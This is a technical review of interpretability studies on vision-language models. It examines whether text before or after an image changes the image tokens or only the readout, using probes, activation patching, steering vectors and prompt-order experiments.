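The selection method may exaggerate the asymmetry. It compares two questions about one picture, which finds heads that respond to the word "usually", and removing those heads should have little effect on answers to the question without that word. When Lietzow and colleagues instead kept the question fixed and swapped the pictures, removing the heads this found changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. They regard this as confirmation because the figures are still below 68%. But in both PaliGemma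 models, removing these heads affected answers about the usual colour more than those about the visible one, so they are not simply the image's counterpart to the first group. The researchers propose testing each question with each picture next.

Lietzow and colleagues do not say whether the image or the question comes first in the prompt. If they used each model's usual layout, the whole difference arises in the readout in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, but in PaliGemma the question may also have changed the image tokens.

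Li and colleagues report that their prompts begin with the same system prompt, followed by the image and then an instruction to either "consider only the image" or "ignore the image". With a causal mask, any difference between the answers therefore comes from how the model reads the image out.

The benchmark has 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge about surroundings, colour, count, size or weight. A model gets credit for a picture only if it prefers the right answer both when told to use the image and when told to ignore it. Choosing at random would score 25%, but six models averaged 14.7%, because a model that always follows the image, or always ignores it, scores zero. The models preferred the image's answer in 45.7% of cases when told to use the image, and the usual answer in 68.9% when told to ignore it. When a sentence stating the same odd fact replaced the picture, the figures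 were 73.9% and 69.5%. The models therefore struggle mainly to follow the image, not to ignore it.

This result, which seems to contradict the idea that models report the image by default, depends on the attribute. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models tended to answer from the image for colour and size, and from their knowledge for surroundings, count and weight. Lietzow and colleagues worked mainly with colour, so "vision by default" may apply mainly to attributes that a model can read directly off an object.

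### Changing the choice with one vector

The untuned models followed both instructions on too few pictures for patching, so Li and colleagues first fine-tuned all six on examples about surroundings. This raised the average score to 52.7% and also helped with the other attributes. They then patched attention outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In each model, a band of at most 12 layers in the middle to upper part of the network controlled the choice.

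Next they looked for a single direction that holds the choice. If h is the last token's state and u is a vector of length 1, then u · h is the amount of u in h. The researchers trained u so that copying only this amount from one run into the other also moved the answer. In use, they drop the instruction from the prompt and set the amount to a fixed number c:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

If h is (3, 1) and u is (1, 0), then setting c to −2 gives h′ = (−2, 1) and leaves the second number unchanged. One value of c pushes the model towards answering from the image, and another pushes it towards answering from its knowledge.

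Applying the vector to the untuned models raised the average score from 14.7% to 37.7%, whereas a random vector lowered it to 5.9%. When the models should have preferred the image's answer, they did so 54.7% of the time, up from 45.7%. The intervention changes only the last token, so the image tokens stay the same. For at least some errors, then, reading out the same image tokens differently seems to be enough to make the models prefer the image's answer.

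This gain could also come from suppressing the usual answer. The score compares only two answers, so a vector that lowers "yellow" because it is the usual answer would raise the relative score of "blue" without using any information from the picture. A useful control would check whether "green" gains as much on "yellow" as "blue" does. When Li and colleagues instead required the model to write the exact answer, the average rose from 8.2% to 17.9%, which is harder to explain by suppression alone.

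### Right in the image tokens, wrong in the answer

Conflicts with common knowledge are not the only cases in which models fail to use what they hold. Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared a model's answers with what the values of its image tokens could do by themselves. They used three tasks:

- finding the point in a second picture that corresponds to a marked point in the first
- choosing which of two pictures has the same art style as a third
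- choosing which of two pictures looks more like a third

For the last two tasks, they averaged the image values within each picture and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the third picture. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Correspondence | Art style | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Model right | 36% | 53.8% | 79.3% |
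| Values right, model wrong | 7.5% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| Values wrong, model right | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of the model's errors where the values were right | 12% | 72% | 89% |

The model barely beat chance (50%) on art style, although its image values were right in about 81% of cases. On correspondence, the image values were wrong in most of the cases the model got wrong, so using them better would help little.

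The figures for art style and similarity probably overstate how much the model fails to report. With two options, some of the correct answers obtained from the values are luck. More importantly, no image token contains the answer "the second picture has the same style". The researchers obtained it by averaging vectors and comparing the averages, and the model may have no equivalent of that calculation. In that case, the image tokens hold the necessary information, but the model can't make the comparison needed to answer.

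In another experiment, the same group changed the readout directly by stopping text tokens from attending to certain image keys in the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. These keys, found in some attention heads, hardly vary from one picture to the next. Blocking them raised the score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen keys in these layers did less well. The intervention did not change how the image tokens attend, so the improvement came from text tokens reading less from them. In the early layers, however, blocking the keys that hardly vary lowered the score to 65.1.

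Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Hidden in plain sight*. By Liu, Kamath and colleagues' summary, the paper finds that vision-language models can do worse than their own vision encoders because they underuse the encoder's information and rely on priors learned from language.

### When decodable information is not usable

A researcher may be able to decode information that is too weak to determine the model's answer. Suppose one number in the banana's representation is 0.3 for blue and −0.3 for yellow, with very little noise. A probe will separate the two colours perfectly. The decoder, however, multiplies this number by 2, and its knowledge about bananas adds −1 in favour of "yellow". For a blue banana the total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the model answers "yellow". Doubling either the stored number or the weight would correct the answer, so whether to blame the representation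 or the readout is partly a matter of choice. An AUC of 1.000 cannot exclude this case, because it does not depend on the size of the signal. Equal distances in successes and failures cannot exclude it either, since the colour could be equally weak in both.

The information may also be in the wrong form. The redrawn animals show that the image tokens contain enough information to draw five legs, but the model still has to count them to answer "five". In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the untuned models scored 2.8% on count questions when the odd fact was in a picture but 60.4% when a sentence stated it.

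How much image information a researcher finds also depends on the decoding method. Liu, Kamath and colleagues mostly compared image values directly, without training a classifier, and their segmentation results dropped steeply in the later layers. Li and colleagues trained a six-layer network and could still reconstruct the image from the model's last layer. The two studies used different models and tasks, but both results could hold for one model if its later layers keep the image in a form that is harder to decode.

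A causal test can show whether a model is able to use a decodable direction. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) takes a direction that represents a position in the image and patches it in at the word that names an object. In ten models, this shifted answers about where the object was. Patching in a direction along the wrong axis, or patching the same direction at a different word, produced a shift of at most 0.03, roughly a tenth of the main effect. Later layers can therefore use this direction at the word that names the object.

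Colour and leg count are coarse properties. Li and colleagues chose them because vision encoders capture them reliably, and their redrawn pictures lost fine texture. Other details may already be weaker before the decoder starts. Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared LLaVA-OneVision's trained encoder, including the connector, with the original SigLIP encoder it came from. The original did better on all six of their visual tasks, for example scoring 59.1 against 51.1 on outlining named objects. The best image values inside the decoder made up the loss on only three of the six. If a model gets small print wrong or misses a thin edge, the cause may therefore be a poor representation, even if the same model calls a blue banana yellow because of a poor readout.

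## Does text placed before the image change how the image is represented?

In a causal decoder, only text in front of an image can change the image tokens, so researchers can study the effect of text on them by moving the text. But moving a question to the front also puts hundreds of image tokens between the question and the answer, which may make the question harder for the model to use. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which effect caused a change. The most useful experiments either measure the image tokens directly or keep a copy of the question next to the answer.

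### What a relevant prefix does to the image tokens

Liu, Kamath and colleagues took the direct approach in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Without asking the model any questions, they tested its image values, the vectors that attention heads carry from image tokens to later tokens, in two kinds of task:

- **Segmentation.** They ran the name or description of an object through the model without the image and took the resulting vector at the last word. They then selected the patches whose values had the highest dot product with this vector. The score measures how well these patches overlap with the object's true outline.
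- **Correspondence.** For a marked point in one picture, such as a cat's left ear, they found the patch in another picture with the most similar value. The score is the percentage of points that they matched correctly.

They then repeated the tests with text before the image. For RefCOCO, where the task is to outline a described object, the text was a caption of the picture. For SPair-71K, a correspondence dataset, it was the name of the object's class. For BDD-10K, a set of driving scenes, it was a sentence giving the time of day and the type of road. They also tested irrelevant text, which described a table with croissants and tea, and wrong text, which named another class or described another driving scene.

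| Text before the image | RefCOCO | SPair-71K | BDD-10K, city by day | BDD-10K, highway by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Irrelevant | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong | not tested | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

Relevant text scored highest in every column, followed by no text, irrelevant text and wrong text. This consistent order is good evidence that the content of the text matters, not just its presence. However, three of the four gains are only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The scores without a prefix come from the best of many heads and layers, and if a different head scores best with each prefix, that choice alone could shift a score by a few tenths of a point.

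The gain of 4.8 points on night-time highways is much larger, but it may not mean that the image tokens describe the scene in more detail. Suppose the prefix adds the same vector s to the value v of every patch, so that the match with a class vector t becomes (v + s) · t = v · t + s · t. The added term s · t is the same for every patch, so it can't change which patches match "road" best, but it can differ between classes. If a patch scores 2.0 for "sky" and 1.8 for "road", and the prefix adds 0.1 to every "sky" score and 0.5 to every "road" score, the patch switches from sky to road. If the researchers gave each patch its best-matching class, the prefix could have helped just by raising the scores of common highway classes in every patch. Subtracting the average change across patches and repeating the test would show how much of the gain remains.

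### How far a question moves the image tokens

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) measured the effect of actual questions on photographs from NaturalBench, a benchmark of difficult questions about natural images. The study compared the image-token states at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B when the image came with a question and when it was shown alone. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 when the question followed the image and 0.86 when it preceded it. In the most affected patches, the similarity fell to 0.62 with the question first.

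The 0.91 is consistent with the causal mask because the system prompt, a short description of a helpful assistant, came before the image in both conditions. When the researchers put the image before the system prompt as well, the similarity was exactly 1.000.

The effect of the question is therefore smaller than 0.86 suggests. The system prompt alone gives a cosine of 0.91, which is an angle of about 24° from the image-only state, and adding the question before the image increases the angle only to about 31°. These angles don't determine how far apart the question-first and question-last states are, because the two may have moved away from the image-only state in different directions. They could be anywhere from about 6° to 55° apart.

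Directly comparing the image-token states under two different questions avoids this problem. Abhinandan and colleagues did this for a single photograph of a living room, asking either which sport was on TV or what the cat was doing. When the image came first, the states were identical for both questions at every layer. When the question came first, their similarity fell with depth, reaching 0.825 at the last layer.

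The researchers subtracted the image-only states from the states under each question, and found that 92 to 96% of the resulting change was common to both questions. They interpret this common part as a signal that a question is present, but it also includes the effect of the system prompt, which the image-only run lacked. The size of the change followed almost the same pattern across the picture for both questions (a correlation of 0.98), and the change was not concentrated on the television or the cat. The researchers treat these findings as suggestive because they come from one photograph.

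Cosine similarity can also hide important changes. Abhinandan and colleagues found that a few dimensions with very large values dominated the size of the change. Suppose a state is (100, 1, 0), where the last two numbers are the strengths of colour and shape. Changing it to (100, 0, 1) replaces colour with shape, yet the cosine similarity is 0.9999. A similarity of 0.86 therefore shows that the states changed, but not how much the change affected colour or shape.

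To see what changed, the researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. When the question came after the image, some patches corresponded to "boy" and "running". When it came before the image, the same patches corresponded to "ahead" and "chase". Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the question steers perception. But the image tokens may have copied the idea of chasing from the question, whether or not the picture shows it. Asking whether the adult is feeding the child would help to separate these explanations. If the patches then corresponded to "feed", the change would reflect the wording of the question rather than a better representation of the picture.

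### Why answers get worse when the question comes first

Putting the question before the image usually makes a model's answers worse, though one might expect it to help the model look for the right things. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) tested three models on three benchmarks, with the question and answer options either before or after the image. Accuracy was 6.1 to 26.1 percentage points lower with the question first. The largest drop was for InternVL2-8B, from 61.6% to 35.5% on MMStar, whose questions require looking at the picture.

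The effect also appears in models that choose from a list of options without generating any text. Zhang (2026) found in *Where the Image Sits* that putting the image last changed 41.0% of these models' choices and lowered accuracy by 18.6 points.

Putting the question both before and after the image lets us separate its effect on the image tokens from its effect on the readout. Abhinandan and colleagues confirmed that the image-token states in Qwen3-VL-8B were identical (cosine similarity 1.000) whether the question came only before the image or on both sides. Any gain from adding the later copy must therefore come from the readout.

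The table gives their results on NaturalBench, where a group of four related image-question pairs counts as correct only if the model gets all four right. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Question first | Question on both sides | Question last | Effect of adding the later copy | Effect of adding the earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.0% | 35.1% | +8.0 | −0.1 |
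| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 19.1% | 27.7% | +8.9 | −8.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 36.5% | 35.5% | +8.9 | +1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.3% | +12.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 25.3% | 22.6% | +2.1 | +2.7 |

The later copy of the question helped every model without changing its image tokens. When the question came first, these models evidently failed to use some of the information in their image tokens. In an extreme case, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first.

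Putting the question before the image can adapt the image tokens better to the question and still make the answers worse. Suppose the model must name the heart's colour, and putting the question first raises the strength of the colour signal at the heart's position from 1 to 1.2. If the question's greater distance from the answer also halves the weight the answer gives to colour, the contribution falls from 1 × 1 = 1 to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Repeating the question after the image could restore the weight and raise the contribution to 1.2.

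The benefit of the earlier copy is much less consistent. Adding it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 8.6 points, even though the question still came right before the answer. This drop does not fit Abhinandan and colleagues' conclusion that the question-first loss lies entirely in the readout. Either the model's altered image tokens were less useful, or the unfamiliar prompt disrupted it in some other way. But on Winoground, which requires matching similar captions to similar pictures, the earlier copy raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 31.8% to 37.5% and Gemma-3-27B from 20.8% to 25.3%.

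Even those gains don't show that the altered image tokens helped, because repeating a question may be useful in itself. A fairer comparison keeps both copies of the question and moves only one. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the earlier knockout study, tested both arrangements in three models. On the six benchmarks their results have in common, putting one copy before the image instead of both after it lowered the average score by about 0.7 points in MiniCPM-o 4.5, 1.2 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 3.8 in Gemma-3-12B. The scores for the two arrangements come from separate sets of runs, so the smallest difference is uncertain. But there is no sign that letting the image tokens attend to the question made these models more accurate.

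Abhinandan and colleagues propose that the readout goes wrong when the question comes before the image because the last token attends too little to the distant question. They examined 150 cases that Qwen3-VL-8B got right with the question last and wrong with the question first. The last token's attention to the question peaked at 0.148 with the question last but only 0.068 with the question first. Choosing cases by whether the answers were right favours large differences, so they also ran an attention knockout on 250 pairs chosen without looking at the answers. With the question last, blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking its attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking attention to the question had almost no effect, and blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

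These results fit the proposal, but they don't prove that the model fails to use a question placed before the image. The image tokens may absorb some information from the question, and the last token could then get information about both the picture and the question from them. Blocking the image tokens would remove both. Accuracy on the 250 pairs was only slightly lower with the question first (57.6%) than with it last (58.8%), so there was very little loss for the knockout to explain.

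Distance also doesn't fully explain the gap between the two orders. The gap grew from about 5 to 8 points as the researchers increased the image from 64 to 324 tokens. But when they placed two or three copies of the image after the question, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 28%, slightly more than the 27.0% with one copy, even though the question was two or three times as far from the answer. The extra copies may have benefits that offset the distance, but more distance doesn't always lead to worse answers.

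Models may also do worse on question-first prompts because they saw few of them in training. Abhinandan and colleagues found some support for this using prompts that included both the image and the question twice. The prompt that started with the image scored 37.4%, while the one that started with the question scored 35.4%.

Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching to find the depth at which putting the question before the image lowers accuracy. Copying states from image-first runs into question-first runs had almost no effect in the early layers but restored accuracy in a narrow band of middle layers. Middle-layer states already combine the effects of everything before them, so this result doesn't show whether the image tokens were altered or just poorly read out. They also corrected the problem by briefly training the decoder on each test question to move its question-first answer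 towards its image-first answer. On MMStar, this raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy from 35.5% to about 61% whichever band of layers they trained, from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24, so it gives little support to the idea that the fault lies in the middle layers.

Gemma-3-27B is the only one of the five models above that did not clearly do worse when the question came before the image. It is also the largest of them and the only one with two-way attention within images, so Abhinandan and colleagues could not tell which of these properties might protect it. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the question first lowered the same model's average score by 4.2 points across 12 other benchmarks, which suggests that neither property protects it reliably.

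### Letting a second copy of the image attend to the question

Zhang and colleagues proposed second-look prompting, a different way to give image tokens access to the question. It repeats the input in the order image, question, image, question. The second copy of the image can attend to both the first image and the first question, and the second question comes right before the answer, as in an ordinary prompt.

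Adding a second copy of the image, with access to the question, raised the average score across 12 benchmarks for all 12 models tested. The mean gain was 0.8 points for the nine open models, and the three commercial models gained 1.1 to 1.7 points. But the second copy also lets the model process the picture again and gives it several hundred more positions in which to compute, so the gains may not come only from access to the question.

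To measure what access to the question adds, the researchers compared this prompt with one that has two images followed by two questions. Both contain the same material, but in the second prompt neither image can attend to a question. The table gives the average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Image, question, question | Image, image, question, question | Image, question, image, question |
|---|---|---|---|
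| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 67.90 | 68.48 | 68.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.73 | 56.18 | 56.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.76 | 68.60 | 69.75 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a second copy of the image helped only when it could attend to the question. Adding a copy that could not do so changed the score by −0.16 points, and moving that copy after the first question added 1.15 points. In the other two models, adding the copy raised the score by 0.58 and 0.45 points, and moving it added another 0.31 and 0.46 points, so the extra copy accounts for about half of the gain or more.

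The differences are small. The researchers estimate that the choice of questions alone gives averages over all 12 benchmarks a standard error of about 0.5 points, although comparisons on the same questions are usually more precise. The two prompts also differ in ways other than whether the second image can attend to the question. The model may have seen alternating images and questions more often in training than two images in a row, and the first question can attend to only one image in the alternating prompt but to both in the other.

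They also tried directly blocking the second image from attending to the first image and the first question. On 447 logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 59.3% with second-look prompting and 55.9% with the block added, a loss of 15 puzzles. The blocked score was slightly below the 56.8% it reached without a second image. Because the first image and the question were blocked together, the result can't show which of them mattered. Blocking only the question would be more informative.

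There is some direct evidence that the question guides how the model processes the second copy of the image. In three pictures, the second copy attended more to the relevant region of the first copy when the second copy came after the question. That region's share of attention rose by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For instance, when the question was about the colour of a football player's bib, attention moved from the kicker and the ball to that player.

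**Blank images can also help.** Zhang and colleagues placed a plain white image between the two copies of the question. On seven reasoning benchmarks, this raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's average score by 1.6 points over repeating the question alone, and by 1.1 points over inserting a copy of the actual picture. The white image contains nothing from the picture, so its tokens must help in some way other than giving the model a second look.

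The researchers suggest that the model uses the added image's tokens as a scratchpad. To test this, they let the last part of the prompt attend only to the added image and itself, not to the original image or question. When the added image was white, MiniCPM-o 4.5 was still 35.8 points more accurate than when it could use only the answer cue. This gain largely disappeared when the white image's tokens could not attend to the original image and question, so they must have stored information from them.

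Random visual noise worked as a scratchpad in Qwen2.5-VL, but white images did not. White images may have failed because the model's encoder produces the same vector for every patch of a uniform image, which makes the tokens hard to use separately.

The states at the white image's positions depend on the question and help produce the answer, so they meet the definition of image-token recoding. But they hold information about another picture and the question, rather than a changed description of the white image. The same could be partly true of a real second copy. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a copy with a quarter of the usual image tokens did as well as a full one (69.95 against 69.75), so the benefit does not seem to depend on fine visual detail.

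A second copy of the image can also make it harder for models to locate objects precisely. On RefCOCOg, where models draw a box around a described object, six models lost an average of 1.1 points. Two copies of the same object at different positions in the prompt may interfere with the coordinates.

How well a model uses the second copy depends on training. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained on single images, which scored slightly lower with second-look prompting than with the standard prompt (47.7 against 48.5). They then trained it further on each format separately, using the same examples. When each resulting model was tested on its own format, the second-look model scored higher (49.7 against 49.0). A low score on an unfamiliar prompt order may therefore reflect the model's training rather than a basic limit on what altered image tokens can do.

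### Controls for text before an image

To study the effect of an instruction on image tokens, it is best to keep the question after the image and change only the text before it, as in the cross-patch example with the red heart. This keeps the question at the same distance from the answer. Several controls are then needed:

- **Texts of equal length.** A longer prefix gives the image tokens more text to attend to. Liu and colleagues' irrelevant sentence has 25 words, whereas their class names are typically a word or two, so the comparison on SPair-71K changes length as well as relevance. Their wrong class names are a closer match.
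- **Irrelevant text.** An image with nothing in front of it is a poor baseline. Decoders often give a lot of attention to the first token of the input, whatever it is, and any prefix takes this place away from the first image patch. An irrelevant text of the same length shows how much of the change any prefix would cause.
- **Wrong text.** A prefix about a dog before a picture of a cat tests whether the match between text and picture matters. If "dog" and "cat" both improve the separation of the animal from its background, the model may only be using the information that there is an animal. A useful variant describes the picture without setting a task. Song and colleagues found that a plain description of the objects did not make the task-relevant ones detectable in the image tokens.
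- **Unchanged image positions.** Equal-length prefixes also keep the image tokens at the same positions, provided that the image has the same size and the software adds no other tokens.

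## Do answers depend on text-induced changes in image tokens?

Text in front of an image can change the image tokens without changing the answer. Song and colleagues tested whether answers depend on such changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and repeated most of the work in InternVL3-8B. Both models have causal decoders, and the text came before the image. The pictures were mostly drawings of two or three objects, with six possible colours and shapes. No two objects in a picture shared a colour or a shape. In the standard drawings, each object covered exactly 4 × 4 image tokens, so the researchers knew which 16 tokens belonged to it.

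### A signal for the relevant object

The first experiment asks whether an object's image tokens reveal that the text is about that object. It uses three tasks:

- **Counting**, with questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" Every red object is relevant.
- **Yes/no**, such as "Is there a circle shape in the image?" Every circle is relevant.
- **Spatial**, such as "What shapes are above the green square?" Only the object above the square is relevant. The square itself is left out of the comparison.

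For each task and decoder layer, the researchers trained a separate probe on 1,000 images to tell relevant objects from irrelevant ones. In all three tasks, accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

As controls, they then replaced the question with an empty text, a description of every object in the picture, or a description of three objects not in it. New probes trained to predict the same labels performed at chance in every layer.

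This result shows that the labels can't be predicted from the pictures alone, but it doesn't show that the text has to set a task. The full description names both relevant and irrelevant objects, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. A description of only the relevant object, such as "An image of a red heart", would show whether mentioning the object is enough. This possibility matters for counting and yes/no questions, where the tokens of a red heart could match the word "red" in the text. It matters less for the spatial task, because the question names only the green square.

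In the spatial task, image tokens enter the decoder row by row, so the causal mask stops the tokens of an object above the green square from attending to the square. Those tokens can carry the signal "above the green square" only if the encoder has already given them information about the square. The tokens of an object below the square can get this information inside the decoder. Measuring probe accuracy separately for "above" and "below" would show how much the signal relies on the encoder's output.

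### Changing which object seems relevant

A model might not use a signal that a probe can find, so Song and colleagues also turned the signal into a vector and added it to the image tokens.

Suppose a picture contains a red heart. The researchers run the model once with "How many shapes are red?" and once with "How many shapes are blue?" The heart is relevant only in the first run. Subtracting its states in the second run from those in the first removes whatever the runs have in common, including most of what the tokens hold about the heart's appearance. Averaging over many pictures and questions also removes most of the effect of particular words. The result for layer ℓ is

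r(ℓ) = average of [h(ℓ) when the object is relevant − h(ℓ) when it is not],

which they scale to length 1. For the spatial task, the two questions differ in direction, such as left and right. For the other tasks, some pairs contrast an attribute with its negation, such as "red" and "not red". Both questions in such a pair contain the word "red", so a simple match with that word cannot produce the difference.

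In InternVL3, the counting and yes/no vectors worked poorly when the researchers included negated pairs, so they left those pairs out. This may be because the model's signal partly reflects a match with the named attribute, which negation does not change.

The researchers then added a multiple of the vector to an object's tokens to make the object seem relevant, or subtracted it to make the object seem irrelevant.

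| Task | Original situation | Intervention | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | One green shape, answer "1" | Subtract from the green shape | "0" |
| Counting | One green shape, answer "1" | Add to another shape, such as a blue cross | "2" |
| Yes/no | One circle, answer "yes" | Subtract from the circle | "no" |
| Yes/no | No circle, answer "no" | Add to another shape | "yes" |
| Spatial | Red circle on the left, blue triangle on the right, question about the left | Subtract from the circle and add to the triangle | The blue triangle |

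Song and colleagues tested this on 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly without intervention. About 60% of the counting answers changed as intended, and nearly all of the yes/no and spatial answers did. Random vectors of the same length did worse in every task. They suggest that counting may not rely entirely on this signal.

Making the model count an extra shape is better evidence than making it miss one. A large random vector can damage a green shape's tokens so badly that the model no longer counts it, but damage is much less likely to make the model count a blue cross as a second green shape. Random vectors did sometimes change "1" to "0" or "yes" to "no" at high strengths, so the researchers used only strengths below the point where random vectors began to change answers.

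The vectors mostly transferred between tasks, except that the spatial vector transferred poorly to counting. For example, a vector from the yes/no questions could redirect a spatial answer. Vectors from the drawings also worked on 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. There, vectors from a different task worked less well than vectors from the same task, but still far better than random ones. In one example, the model was asked for all objects to the left of a bottle, and the intervention made it name the wine glass on the other side. A spatial answer counted as a success only if it named the new object and no longer named the old one.

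This transfer is good evidence that the vector carries a general signal that an object matters to the request, but weaker evidence about how much the text's own change matters. The researchers applied the vector across 15 consecutive layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28, and chose the block of layers and the strength that worked best on validation examples. They reported results on separate test examples, so this choice should not inflate the success rates much. But the rates are for the most effective intervention they found. They also scaled the vector to length 1, which discards the size of the change the text normally causes.

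The residual stream also carries each addition forward. To use invented numbers, if the vector points in a similar direction in every layer, adding it at strength 10 in 15 layers could build up to a change of 150, when the text normally causes a change of only 20. Repeating the experiment with the average difference between the two prompts at each layer would show whether a change of ordinary size can alter an answer.

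### Stronger shape or colour signals

The second finding, which Song and colleagues call attribute modulation, concerns the object's colour and shape. To measure it, they made a concept vector for each colour and shape from 1,000 images with no text in front. For red, it is

V_red = (μ_red − μ_all) / ‖μ_red − μ_all‖,

where μ_red is the average state of red objects and μ_all is the average state of all objects. The projection of a state h onto this vector is the dot product h · V_red. The researchers computed it for each of an object's 16 tokens and averaged the results.

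As a toy example, let μ_red be (5, 2) and μ_all be (2, 2). The difference is (3, 0), which normalizes to V_red = (1, 0). If the heart's state is (6, 3) after one text and (7, 3) after another, its projection onto V_red rises from 6 to 7.

The researchers compared projections in three ways, with 5,000 images each.

One experiment compared the two "Focus on…" prompts from the start of this report with a baseline text that described all objects. The shape prompt mainly raised the projection onto each object's true shape, and the colour prompt mainly raised the projection onto its true colour. The effect was larger for shape. Copying words from the text cannot explain these increases, because the baseline also names the colours and shapes.

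Each picture contained two large overlapping objects, and the text asked the model to describe either the one in front or the one behind. The objects shared most of the picture, so the researchers averaged over all image tokens. Each text raised the projections onto the colour and shape of the object it asked about, though neither text named a particular colour or shape.

The researchers asked the model either what was to the left of a landmark, such as a blue square, or what was to its right. They compared the same object's tokens under both questions. In late layers, the tokens' projections onto the object's own colour and shape were clearly higher when the question was about that object.

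As a control, all three comparisons included colours and shapes that were absent from the picture. In the front/back test, projections onto these stayed near zero, which rules out a rise in projections onto all colours and shapes. Projections onto absent shapes fell under the shape prompt, as did projections onto absent colours under the colour prompt. Song and colleagues interpret this as active suppression.

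Part of that fall follows from how they built the vectors. If all six shapes are equally common, μ_all is the average of the six shape averages, so the six differences μ_shape − μ_all add up to zero. Raising the projection onto one shape must then lower the projections onto others. If the six differences are equally long, a rise of 5 for "heart" means an average fall of 1 for each of the other five shapes. Falling projections onto absent shapes are therefore not separate evidence of suppression.

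The left/right result could also occur if the text lengthened all the heart's vectors without changing their direction. If they became 20% longer, the projection onto red would rise from 6 to 7.2, the projection onto "heart" would rise by the same percentage, and projections close to zero would barely change. The model would then be strengthening everything about the heart, including its position, rather than its colour and shape in particular. The shape/colour comparison avoids this problem because longer vectors would raise both projections under the same prompt.

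Another analysis found a similar pattern without concept vectors. The researchers used 36 pictures of single objects, one for each combination of colour and shape, and measured how similar the objects' tokens were. Compared with the colour prompt, the shape prompt made the tokens of differently shaped objects less similar in layers 16, 19 and 22. The colour prompt had a weaker effect, making the tokens of same-coloured objects more similar by layers 25 and 28. Shape explained the similarities better than colour did under both prompts, but by less under the colour prompt.

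In the spatial task, the stronger colour and shape signals appeared several layers after the probes could first detect which object was relevant. Song and colleagues propose that middle layers identify the relevant object and later layers then strengthen its attributes. This order makes sense because a model must identify the object to the left of the blue square before it can strengthen that object's attributes.

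Timing alone does not show that the first signal causes the second. The two measures also differ in sensitivity, because a probe can learn to use a small difference in any direction, while the projections only measure changes along fixed directions. A direct test would be to add the relevance vector to the other object in the middle layers and check whether that object's colour and shape signals become stronger in later layers.

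### Freezing the relevant object

To test whether answers depend on the stronger attributes, the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens from a chosen layer onward in the spatial task. They ended the prompt with a request to answer with just the object's colour or shape. They then measured the logit gap at the last token:

G = logit of the relevant object's colour − logit of the other object's colour.

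The effect of freezing is ΔG = G_frozen − G_normal. A negative value means the model favours the correct colour less with freezing than without it. The shape test compares the logits of the two shapes in the same way.

Suppose the relevant object is a red heart and the other is a green triangle. In the invented numbers below, freezing lowers the gap by 1.5 for two different pictures. The last column covers only these two words.

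| | Logit of "red" | Logit of "green" | Gap | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, normal | 18 | 12 | 6 | 99.8% |
| First picture, frozen | 17 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| Second picture, normal | 14 | 13 | 1 | 73% |
| Second picture, frozen | 13 | 13.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The model still answers "red" for the first picture but switches to "green" for the second, so the change in the gap does not determine whether the answer changes.

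Song and colleagues found that freezing lowered the gap for both colour and shape, whichever layer it started from. Starting earlier generally lowered the gap more, but there was still an effect when freezing began in the last few layers, where the attribute signals change most. They don't report how many answers changed. In the steering experiments, Qwen2.5-VL answered 99% of the spatial questions correctly, so most of its normal gaps may be large enough that a moderate drop wouldn't change the answer. They repeated the probes, the steering and the three projection tests on InternVL3, but not the freezing.

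Other research also suggests that freezing image tokens can have little effect on accuracy. In *ShortV*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze all image tokens in 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 decoder layers, choosing the layers where this changed the output least. Accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, fell from 61.9% to 60.9%. Across seven benchmarks, the model kept 99.0% of its average score with image tokens frozen in 19 layers, and 92.2% with them frozen in 24.

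Freezing is an imperfect causal test because it also blocks updates unrelated to the text. In LLaVA's usual layout, all of the blocked updates are unrelated to the text, and freezing 24 layers still lowered the scores, so losing such updates could also explain the smaller logit gap in Qwen2.5-VL. Freezing also makes late layers read states from an earlier depth, which they may not handle well.

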